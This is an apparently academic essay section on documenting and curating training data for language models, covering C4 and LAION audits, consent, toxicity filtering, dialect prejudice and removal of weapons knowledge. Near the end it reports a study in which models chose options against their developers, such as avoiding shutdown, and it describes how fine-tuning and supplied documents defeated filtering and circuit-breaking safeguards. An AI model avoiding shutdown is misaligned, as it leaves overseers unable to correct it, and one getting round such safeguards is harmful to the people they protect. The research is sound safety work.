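Bender and colleagues do not estimate c, the cost per document. If it were 30 cents, a budget of $1 million would cover about 3.3 million documents. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) report in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which Google researchers built by filtering a single snapshot of the web, contains about 365 million documents. At 30 cents each, documenting them all would cost about $110 million.

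Thirty cents a page is, if anything, too little. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) paid people $25 to $30 an hour to label websites for their study *Consent in Crisis*. At $30 an hour, 30 cents pays for 36 seconds of work, but the average page in C4 has about 430 tokens, which takes most people more than a minute just to read.

Taken literally, the rule would have prevented C4, and developers now train on corpora many times larger. But a corpus could count as "thoroughly documented" without a person describing every page. A team could document each website, only the biggest websites, or a random sample of pages, or it could have a language model read everything. The costs below assume ten minutes of work, or $5, per website and ten cents per million tokens the model reads.

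| What the team documents | How many | Assumed cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every page in C4, by hand | 365 million | $0.30 each | $110 million |
| Every website in C4, by hand | 15.9 million | $5 each | $80 million |
| The 2,000 largest websites, by hand | 2,000 | $5 each | $10,000 |
| A random sample of pages, by hand | 10,000 | $0.30 each | $3,000 |
| Every page, by language model | 156 billion tokens | $0.10 per million tokens | $16,000 |

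Documenting every website instead of every page saves little effort, because C4 has only about 23 pages from the average site. Working down from the largest sites takes far less effort, and the team would learn who runs each one and what its terms of use allow. It would learn much less about the writers on a site like Reddit, where millions of strangers post.

Cheap language models have changed the calculation more than anything else since 2021. At the assumed price, a model can process a page for about 0.004 cents, so $1 million would cover more than 20 billion pages. The budget rule therefore hardly limits collection any more if documentation means only facts that a program can read off the page. But the rule is as strict as ever if documentation must also record who wrote the page and whether they agreed to its use, since those facts are usually not on the page.

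### What a sample can show

Reading a random sample is the cheapest option in the table, and for common kinds of content it works well. If a fraction p of the corpus belongs to some category and a team reads n pages picked at random, then 95% of the time its estimate will fall within about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the true figure. For a category that makes up 1% of the corpus, a sample of 10,000 gives a margin of about 0.2 percentage points. The size of the corpus does not appear in the formula, so the same $3,000 would buy the same precision for a corpus a hundred times as large as C4.

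Dodge and colleagues describe a project in which 51 volunteers, who between them spoke 70 languages, judged the quality of five multilingual corpora. They found that in one corpus, more than 10% of the text in each of 11 languages was pornographic.

Rare content is another matter. The chance that a sample of n pages contains at least one example of something that makes up a fraction p of the corpus is

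$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the item occurs once in a million pages, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing one, although C4 would hold about 365 such pages. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one, the team would have to read about three million pages, for $900,000. Missing the item is a serious problem if it is somebody's medical record, though it hardly matters if the text is harmless.

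### The archival model

Bender and colleagues used archives as an example of how much effort data collection deserves. In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2019) describe how archivists decide what a collection is for and then look for material. Machine-learning researchers more often start with whatever is easy to get, such as Twitter posts or online news, so the source determines what the dataset covers. Jo and Gebru call the archivists' approach "interventionist" and the researchers' approach "laissez-faire", and many real projects fall between the two.

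At the Hoover Archives at Stanford, for example, committees write a mission statement, which names the topics that concern the archive, and a narrower policy on what to collect and where to search. Curators then appraise each group of documents for its fit with the mission, its rarity and the authenticity of its origin. Processors index the material folder by folder, and may discard items that are irrelevant or would invade someone's privacy. The archivists record these decisions as well as the contents, so later readers can find out what was turned away. Datasheets for web crawls rarely include such a record.

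Jo and Gebru tried the approach on GPT-2's training corpus, which held 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to. They drafted a mission statement in which they acknowledged where the text came from and how little it had been curated. They also drafted one for a companion dataset of colloquial American English from people who seldom write online. To build it, a team would list who was missing (older people, rural people and recent immigrants, among others), ask community archives what they held, and send staff or recording kits to gather oral histories.

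Selective data collection would be slow, and Jo and Gebru admit that full-time staff and careful records are expensive at scale. They suggest that institutions share the cost through consortia, as libraries do, but library consortia have struggled with bureaucracy and unequal power, and technology companies may refuse to share proprietary data. They also concede that selective collection concentrates power among the people who choose the data. Until the 1960s, archives kept mostly the papers of governments and elites.

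Linguists have built corpora with this kind of care, including the British National Corpus. Its makers negotiated with publishers and recorded what kinds of speakers and writing it covered. The corpus contains about 100 million words, and C4 is roughly 1,500 times larger.

### The 2021 argument over curation

In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, the natural language processing researcher Yoav Goldberg (2021) endorsed most of the stochastic parrots paper but thought it wrongly targeted model size. He argued that a small model trained on bad data can be just as racist as a large one, so people who worry about size may wrongly conclude that small models are safe. After Gebru replied that "size" included the size of the training data, he added that the paper shows only that a large dataset is not necessarily a good one. If someone managed to collect a large, high-quality dataset, he saw no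 reason to expect it to be worse than a small one.

The budget rule is part of an answer. Size matters because documenting each extra document costs money, and a developer with a bigger budget may collect more. On this reading, Goldberg's position is close to the paper's, since neither objects to a large corpus that somebody has examined.

A stronger objection is that larger datasets make models more capable. The Google researchers who built ALIGN, a model of images and text, defended using more than a billion uncurated image captions by arguing that costly curation limits the size of datasets and so holds models back. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) criticised this as the belief that "scale beats noise".

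In *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, Anna Rogers (2021) collected the objections to curation and answered each one. She replied to the argument from scale that the systems of the day were still brittle and worked badly on cases that their training data covered thinly. This reply is weaker now, because developers kept enlarging their corpora and their models became far more capable. Her other point, that scale is an inefficient way to teach something rare, has held up better. One model had learned irregular English verbs from fewer than 10 million tokens, but after 30 billion it still did poorly on certain rules for forming English questions. Developers can look for examples of rare cases instead of waiting for a bigger crawl to contain enough of them.

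Even so, a developer who follows the rule and cannot raise a larger budget has to accept a smaller corpus, and will probably fall behind competitors who ignore the rule. Rogers's reply does not remove that disadvantage.

Goldberg also objected to the paper's viewpoint, which he called North American and left-leaning. He read it as asking for models that reflect the world as its authors think it should be. One could just as reasonably want a model that reflects how people use language. A model trained on text without slurs will not recognise them, so it would make a poor moderator, and someone has to decide what counts as a slur. Scholars who use models to study past societies also need the prejudices left in.

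Some readers commented under Goldberg's piece that the paper warns of risks and does not prescribe what a model may say. He added a note accepting that others might read it that way. Rogers agreed with him that nobody should clean a corpus meant for studying the world as it is. But she argued that text Reddit users linked to represents Reddit users, and that the trouble starts when a developer presents a model trained on it as general-purpose. A reviewer had told her that web corpora are now so large that they amount to "the entire data universe". She replied that much speech never reaches the public web, because people lack access or private platforms keep it.

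Rogers's main point is that taking whatever a crawler collects is also a form of selection. She grants that no selection is correct everywhere. For example, discrimination by skin tone is a proxy for race in the United States, but for ethnicity, caste and class in India. She therefore asks dataset makers to record whatever categories they used. Her argument is convincing for documentation but less so for curation, since a developer could accept all of it, record that the corpus is whatever the crawler found, and change nothing.

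### Documenting C4 after the fact

Dodge and colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper, documented C4 after other people had already trained models on it. They looked at where the text came from, what it contained, and what the filters had removed.

The largest single source of text in C4 was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of those were probably machine translations. C4 also contained about 34 million tokens from American military sites. Just over half of the pages in a sample were hosted in the United States. India has many millions of English speakers but hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, although server location is a rough guide to where a writer lives. The corpus also included some test questions that researchers use to evaluate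 language models. For one summarisation test, it contained nearly 25% of the reference answers word for word.

Dodge and colleagues' best-known finding concerns the pages removed from C4 by a list of about 400 obscenities. The list removed about 30 million documents, or 8%, based on a comparison with a version of C4 made without it. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mostly sexual, while others concerned medicine, law and politics.

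They then used a statistical model to guess the dialect of each page. The list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. After filtering, only 0.07% of the corpus was in African American English. The dialect model was trained on tweets, which differ from web pages, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but the gap is large. The evidence on pages about gay people is more mixed. In a sample of removed pages, the researchers judged 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, so most of the sampled pages were the sort that the list was meant to catch.

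This work disproves the strongest version of the claim that web-scale data cannot be documented after it is collected. Dodge and colleagues, a small team, described C4's main sources and the effects of one filter after reading only a sliver of the text. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) annotated the people in an entire collection of 400 million images, four years after its release. Neither team could recover facts that nobody had recorded. Dodge and colleagues declined to guess the identities of individual writers, which they thought infeasible and ethically questionable, and they left personal information and copyrighted text for others to measure.

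### LAION and the images nobody had checked

LAION is a German non-profit that publishes very large datasets of images and captions, though LAION (2023) has stressed that the datasets contain links to images on the public web, not the images themselves. Birhane and colleagues examined LAION-400M within weeks of its release in 2021. They began with LAION's search tool and found that innocent queries such as "aunty", "Latina" and "mummy" returned pornography.

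That might have been the search tool's fault, so they downloaded the captions and addresses for all 414 million entries. Among the entries whose captions contained a given word, they counted how many also had a term such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or address. The share was 34% for "desi", a word for people and things from South Asia, 28% for "Latina" and 16% for "nun". LAION's own software had labelled very few of these as unsafe. For "desi", it had labelled 164 of the 11,782 suspect entries.

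The percentages are uncertain because the program may have matched parts of words, as simple string searches do, in which case "hot" would also have caught "photo" and "hotel". Birhane and colleagues acknowledged that good filtering needs a more sophisticated method. The pornographic search results don't depend on the count. An audit of LAION data had at least one practical effect. PBS reported that Google decided in 2022 against releasing Imagen, an image generator built on a LAION dataset, after an audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

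LAION later released LAION-5B, which has more than five billion entries and became training data for Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched it for images of child sexual abuse, as he describes in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). Child-protection organisations keep databases of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known abuse images. Some hashes match only identical files, while a tool called PhotoDNA also matches altered copies. Thiel compared LAION's entries with these databases, then used classifiers and searches for similar images to find new candidates, which outside organisations checked. The researchers never viewed the images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

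He found 3,226 suspected images, according to Courthouse News' *AI text-to-image generators being trained on images of child sexual abuse*. LAION says he validated 1,008 working links. That is about one entry in 5.8 million, so a random sample of 10,000 entries would have had roughly a 0.2% chance of including one.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. In *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, LAION (2024) reports that it compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations, along with Thiel's own, and removed 2,236 links. It did not need to open the links because it had stored a hash of every image in early 2023, originally to stop anyone from inserting false ones into the dataset.

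LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links. The figure is an upper bound only for images that the organisations already knew about. LAION concedes that filters alone are not reliable enough and recommends that anyone building a web-scale dataset use the hash lists from the start. The cleaned version does not affect older copies, since no central authority controls a dataset that thousands of people have downloaded.

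### CommonPool and the limits of an honest datasheet

DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B, contains 12.8 billion images with captions. Its makers did much of what advocates of documentation ask. They published a datasheet warning that the dataset very probably contained sensitive information. They also ran face-detection software, and the download program blurs the detected faces unless the user turns blurring off.

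*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), coauthored by Jamie Morgenstern, one of the designers of datasheets, audited the DataComp CommonPool dataset. It found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that the dataset contained at least 136,000 images of people's résumés and at least 100 million faces that the blurring software had missed. The dataset's record of where faces appear, which is meant to protect people, also makes it easier for anyone to extract the faces.

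The faces make up about 0.8% of the images, so a random sample of 10,000 would have contained about 80, and the makers could have discovered the problem in a day or two. Résumés are much rarer, at about one image in 94,000, so the same sample would have had only a 10% chance of including one.

CommonPool's datasheet was truthful but did not protect people. The makers intended the dataset for academic research and did not condone its use in deployed products, but they released the table of links under a licence that permits commercial use. By the time Hong and colleagues wrote their paper, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. LAION's researchers had likewise advised against using LAION-5B in deployed systems without careful investigation, but companies built products on it that millions of people use. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked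 to have them removed, a LAION researcher replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

### Licences and consent

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers led from MIT, documents where training data come from and on what terms they can be used. Its first large audit, in 2023, traced more than 1,800 text datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. Popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of them, and the licences they did give were often wrong. In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) explain that the problem is worst in collections that combine hundreds of older datasets, because the original record can be lost each time a dataset is repackaged.

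In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre and colleagues studied what website owners allowed. They sampled the 2,000 largest sites in each of three web-text corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma) and added 10,000 sites at random. They hired people to label about 6,000 of the sites. Software then traced each site's terms of service and robots.txt file month by month from 2016 to April 2024. Owners use robots.txt to tell crawlers where they may go.

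In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three corpora came from sites whose instructions to crawlers completely excluded at least one AI or web-archiving organisation. By April 2024 the share was 5–7%, and 20–33% among the largest sites. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4 in some way. These terms often conflicted with the crawler instructions, so an owner might forbid AI training in the terms but still allow crawlers. Probably few of these owners were thinking of language models when C4's pages were collected in April 2019, and Longpre and colleagues do not treat their earlier lack of restrictions as consent.

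Their method shows that documenting data by source is affordable. At the $5 a site assumed above, the labelling would have cost about $30,000 for corpora drawn from up to 45 million sites. But permissions change, so a record of them needs a date and someone to keep it current.

### What automated searches miss

A program that searches a corpus can find only what somebody has thought to describe, for example in a list of words or a database of hashes. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel began his search in September 2023 because another researcher had noticed worrying keywords in a dataset's captions and told him. By then, critics had been finding pornography in LAION's data for two years, and the hash databases already existed. Thiel scanned only LAION's data for his report, so other public datasets may contain similar images.

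Someone can think of a category and still describe it badly. Dodge and colleagues point out that people can be hateful without using a bad word, and that the same word can be a slur from one speaker and friendly from another.

Some methods can find content that nobody was looking for. Ranking the websites in C4 by size, for example, put patents at the top. Duplicates are also easy to count without knowing what they contain, and *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) reports that they make up nearly 30% of one LAION dataset of two billion English captions. But rankings and clusters draw attention to what is common, so they usually miss content that is both rare and unexpected. Random samples and targeted searches usually miss it too, which helps anyone who deliberately plants documents in a corpus.

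### Corpora built with documentation in mind

Auditors work on corpora that others have finished. A few groups have tried to document large corpora as they built them, mostly by documenting sources rather than individual pages. The OSCAR project, which builds a multilingual corpus from web crawls, warned in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) that keeping a large, manually curated corpus up to date is very expensive.

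BigScience, an international collaboration of volunteers, came closest to the archival model. For its 2022 ROOTS corpus, participants around the world proposed and catalogued sources in their own languages. Angelina McMillan-Major, who also worked on the stochastic parrots paper, helped lead this effort. ROOTS holds 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. About 62% came from the chosen sources and the rest from OSCAR, because the volunteers could not find enough text by hand. BLOOM, the model trained on ROOTS, was about as large as GPT-3 but did somewhat worse on English tests, as might be expected of a model trained on so many languages.

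The Allen Institute for AI released Dolma, a corpus of about 3 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, with a datasheet and the software it had used for filtering. The institute's first OLMo model, trained on Dolma and released in early 2024, roughly matched Meta's Llama 2 of the same size on common-sense tests. The institute has since published Dolma 3, which has about 9 trillion tokens. In late 2025, a model trained on a selection from Dolma 3 came close to the performance of a leading Chinese model of similar size.

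The Common Pile, also from 2025, contains 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, all of it in the public domain or openly licensed. Its developers used it to train models with 7 billion parameters, which performed about as well as Llama 1 and 2 models trained with similar computing power. Those Llama models were two or more years old by then. Apertus, which Swiss universities released the same year, has up to 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages. Its developers checked websites' current robots.txt files and removed text from older crawls if the owners had since opted out. In their own tests, Apertus was roughly level with Llama 3.1, then about a year old.

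These projects show that developers can document a corpus of trillions of tokens by source and still train a useful model on it. None of the models was the best of its day, but their makers had far less computing power than the leading companies, so documentation may explain little of the gap. The companies with the strongest models could help show whether documentation weakens a model, but most do not disclose what they train on.

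## Whether changing the training data changes the model

Suppose a datasheet shows that a corpus contains thousands of racist forum posts, and the developer deletes them. Deleting them prevents harm only if a model trained on the remaining text behaves better. Bender and colleagues could not show that it would, because their evidence was that patterns in models' output matched patterns in the corpus. A more direct test is to train two models that differ only in their data and compare them. Such tests are expensive, so most published ones use models with one to seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

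### Filtering out toxic text

Researchers at DeepMind ran one of the first such tests, reported in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). They trained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, and three more on versions of C4 without the documents that scored above a certain level of toxicity. The scores, from 0 to 1, came from the Perspective API. Each model continued 100,000 prompts from web text 25 times each, and the researchers counted how often at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

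They also measured each model's loss on ordinary human text, which for a passage of n tokens is

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the words people actually wrote. A model with high loss on some kind of text handles that kind of text badly.

| Highest toxicity score allowed | Documents kept | Toxic at least once, non-toxic prompts | Toxic at least once, toxic prompts | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text |
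|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 44% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Removing toxic text from the training data made the model produce less of it, and human raters agreed that the output had improved. Evidence for this causal link was missing in 2021. Removing the first 15% of documents brought more than half of the improvement on non-toxic prompts. The strictest filter removed nearly four-fifths of the corpus, and the resulting model predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered text.

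Welbl and colleagues got better results by leaving the corpus alone and filtering the model's output, which required no retraining. They had the original model write up to four continuations and used a separate classifier to choose a harmless one. This cut the rate of toxic continuations to 5% for non-toxic prompts and 31% for toxic ones. Adding the strictest data filter cut the rates to 1% and 8%.

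Some text still scored as toxic when it was not. After the strongest interventions, human raters disagreed with most of the high toxicity scores. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictest-filter model's continuations that scored above 0.5.

### The cost to minority dialects

A few months earlier, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) had found in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that detoxification hurts some groups more than others. They took a version of GPT-2 with about 350 million parameters, left its pretraining corpus unchanged, and tried four ways to detoxify it: fine-tuning it on non-toxic comments, two methods that steer its word choice during generation, and picking the least toxic of ten outputs.

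They measured perplexity, which is $e^L$. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The original model's perplexity was about three times higher on tweets in African American English than on tweets with the same meaning in White-aligned English. At the strongest setting of the other steering method, it was almost 400 times higher. Crowdworkers found that the detoxified models' continuations were more likely to go off topic when the prompt was in African American English.

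Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern when they filtered the corpus itself. Their unfiltered model already had a higher loss on tweets in African American English (5.53, against 4.77 for White-aligned English), and filtering widened the gap. The unfiltered model also did about equally well on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors, but the filtered models did worse on those about women.

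After the strictest filtering, the model handled African American English less well, but its replies to people who write in that dialect were also less toxic. Human raters put the average toxicity of those replies at 0.11 before the filtering and 0.02 after, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The trouble comes largely from the labels used to train the toxicity classifiers. Annotators who do not know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Much abuse is also aimed at minorities, so words for those groups appear disproportionately in the toxic examples. A data statement describing the annotators would have warned users about the first problem. Welbl and colleagues think that less biased classifiers could reduce the harm to minorities. That seems right, but developers who filter with current classifiers are still making some people's language harder for the model to process.

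### Recognising toxicity, and other side effects

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on altered versions of C4 and the Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were the worst at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning on that task. On every test, the model that recognised toxicity best had been trained on a corpus with its *least* toxic documents removed. This supports Goldberg's objection that a model that has never seen slurs would make a poor moderator.

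Heavy filtering also reduced performance on questions unrelated to toxicity. When the researchers kept only 61% of C4, scores on question-answering tests fell by 2.7% on average. Some of that loss may come from training on less text.

Other effects were harder to foresee. Filtering out low-quality pages improved most abilities but made the models more likely to produce toxic text, although the low-quality and high-quality pages were about equally toxic. Books were among the best-written and most profane sources in the Pile. Removing them reduced toxic output by about 6% but also lowered question-answering scores. A developer could learn from a good datasheet that a corpus contains books with swearing in them, but would have to train a model without the books to find out how removing them affects it.

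Longpre and colleagues also tested the effect of a corpus's age, using web snapshots from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. Models did worse on news, tweets and scientific papers from years further from their snapshot, and fine-tuning on text from those years did not eliminate the loss. The tests measured accuracy rather than attitudes, so they only partly support Bender and colleagues' warning about "value-lock". The results still give dataset makers a good reason to state when they collected their data, which most dataset papers leave out.

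### When some toxic text helps

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining, so its behavior after correction is what matters. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from zero to 25%.

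Before steering, models trained on more 4chan text generally produced more toxic output. On one set of prompts, the average toxicity score out of 100 was 41 for the clean model and 50 for the model trained on data with 10% 4chan text. The researchers then applied activation steering, which finds a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it while the model writes. With weak steering, the clean model's score fell to 36 and the other model's to 16, at almost the same loss on ordinary text.

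Direct preference optimisation, a common kind of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse answers, gave a similar result, with 39 for the clean model and 27 for the one trained partly on 4chan text. After ordinary fine-tuning, the two models hardly differed. The benefit peaked at around 10–15% 4chan text, depending on the method.

Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it damages other abilities, and that more examples make the representation more distinct. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity detected toxic text more accurately in the model whose training data included 4chan, which fits this explanation.

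This result challenges the idea that developers should keep bad text out of the training data. But the models were small, and an automatic scorer judged the output. Steering also works only while it is on, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave it off and have the more toxic of the two models. The case for documentation still holds, because a developer who wants a particular share of toxic text has to know how much the corpus already contains.

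### Prejudice that post-training conceals

The toxicity experiments measured language that a reader would recognise as offensive, but prejudice can also affect a model's judgements without appearing in any single sentence. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) looked for this kind of prejudice with a technique from sociolinguistics in which people hear the same speaker in two dialects and rate each voice.

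They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what the writer was like. For example, one writer says "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the other says "I am so happy". The prompts never mention race. For each adjective a, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave it after the two versions, in essence

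$$q(a)=\ln p(a\mid\text{dialect version})-\ln p(a\mid\text{standard version})$$

A positive value means the dialect makes the adjective more likely. For GPT-4, the adjectives most strongly linked to African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans by name, its top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Psychologists have surveyed Americans' stereotypes with similar lists of adjectives since 1933, and the models' hidden associations were more negative than any those surveys had recorded.

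The associations also affected hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and chose the death penalty more often for murder defendants who gave a statement in the dialect. Larger models were no better. Training on human feedback improved what models said about African Americans but left the dialect prejudice in place, so the gap between the two widened.

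A likely reason is that human raters usually compare several answers to one message and do not see how the model answers the same message in another dialect. An answer that recommends a job as a cleaner may look harmless beside the alternatives. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares that answer with the model's answer to the same message in standard English.

Later studies have found related biases in newer models. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models whose parameters anyone can download, some before post-training and some after. They wrote prompts about choosing a tenant, a neighbour and a roommate, and used 260 sentences in four varieties of English. All ten models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Nigerian Pidgin generally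 fared worst.

Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige, did better than standard American English when the question was about a tenant, but worse as the relationship became closer. This suggests that the models respond to a dialect's status as well as to the race or nationality it signals. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and two native speakers checked them, so those results are less certain than the results for African American English, which were based on real tweets. The study measured probabilities and did not observe any landlord's decisions.

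The way a user frames a question can also affect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when tweets were rated in matched pairs than when they were rated singly. An employer who asks a model to rank two applicants may therefore get a more biased result than one who asks about each separately.

Post-training can also introduce new bias. Developers often guide reinforcement learning with a reward model, which learns from people's ratings how to score answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American English than on White mainstream English, and often gave it lower scores. Documentation therefore needs to cover the people who rate answers as much as the people who wrote the corpus.

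*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a more promising result. It tested whether models continue a passage in the dialect it began in, and all six favoured standard English. Activation steering shifted this preference more than prompting or fine-tuning did. However, the test concerned how models write, and reducing that bias may not change what they infer about a writer's character.

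None of these studies retrained a model on a different corpus to see whether the prejudice would disappear. Humans hold the same stereotypes and write them down, so the corpus is the likely source. But the stereotypes may be spread across millions of ordinary sentences, and a curator would struggle to decide which ones to delete.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Facts are a more promising target. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models with little knowledge of biological weapons. For safety, they worked with proxy knowledge, specialised biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the relevant documents.

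The filter first looked for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". Most documents had fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the corpus. A classifier could then review only the rest, so filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, about 8% of the pretraining corpus.

A model could score 46% on the usual multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also tested the models without showing them the options together. On this second test, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

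The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Other researchers had usually undone post-training safeguards with at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant biology. The team also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic, for comparison. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to make it stop working.

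Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, they report the result as a share of the model's advantage over chance:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 33\%$$

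Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities. But the unfiltered model had so little knowledge that the experiment could not show a large effect, and they do not give its size.

A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at classifying made-up test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. When the researchers used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting model's harmful knowledge increased slightly. The filter's accuracy on a test set, which documentation would normally report, did not predict its effect on the model.

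*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) improved on these methods by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, which preserves more of the useful text. The technique worked better on larger models, up to about seven billion parameters. The paper warns that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract that contained each answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

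How much this weakness matters depends on what the model adds to the documents it retrieves. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a document with a search tool could also read it without a model's help. That is a fair point about simple facts, but it is less reassuring when a capable agent can find 50 papers, explain them to a beginner and work out which steps are missing. Filtering may be most useful for information that is hard to find online. A company that runs its own model could also benefit from the model's ability to use retrieved documents, by keeping sensitive papers in a database that only vetted researchers can search.

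### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Developers can also change a corpus by adding to it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on the text about AI in its training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them against the developers' intentions, such as avoiding a shutdown. With an ordinary corpus, the model picked the bad option 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI reduced this to 31%, while adding synthetic stories and articles about AI systems that behave badly raised it to 51%. Adding similar documents about AI systems that behave well, at about 1% of the corpus, reduced it to 9%. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose the bad option 9% of the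 time, against 34% for the model with the ordinary corpus. The model with the bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, much as Li and colleagues found with 4chan. The researchers had written the documents to match many of the scenarios, but the good examples worked about as well on scenarios they had held back. It is less clear how far the result extends to current systems, because the models only chose between written options and their post-training involved no reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

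### Which harms curation can reach

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a distinction between precise knowledge and general tendencies that fits much of this evidence. Precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a model trained without them lacks that knowledge and is hard to teach it later. A tendency such as rudeness requires no rare facts, so a model can pick it up or be pushed into it in many ways. They retested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxicity and found them not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered text.

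The case for removing data is strongest for dangerous knowledge, at least when the model cannot look the information up. Filtering also reduces toxic language, but the filters tested so far have made models worse at handling minority dialects and text about minorities. Checking or steering the output worked better than filtering in experiments by Welbl and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, so a developer who controls the finished model would probably do better to filter lightly and correct afterwards. The case for filtering is stronger when anyone can download and alter the model. Neither approach has eliminated dialect prejudice. Standard post-training mostly hides it, but steering is worth trying on the stereotypes themselves.

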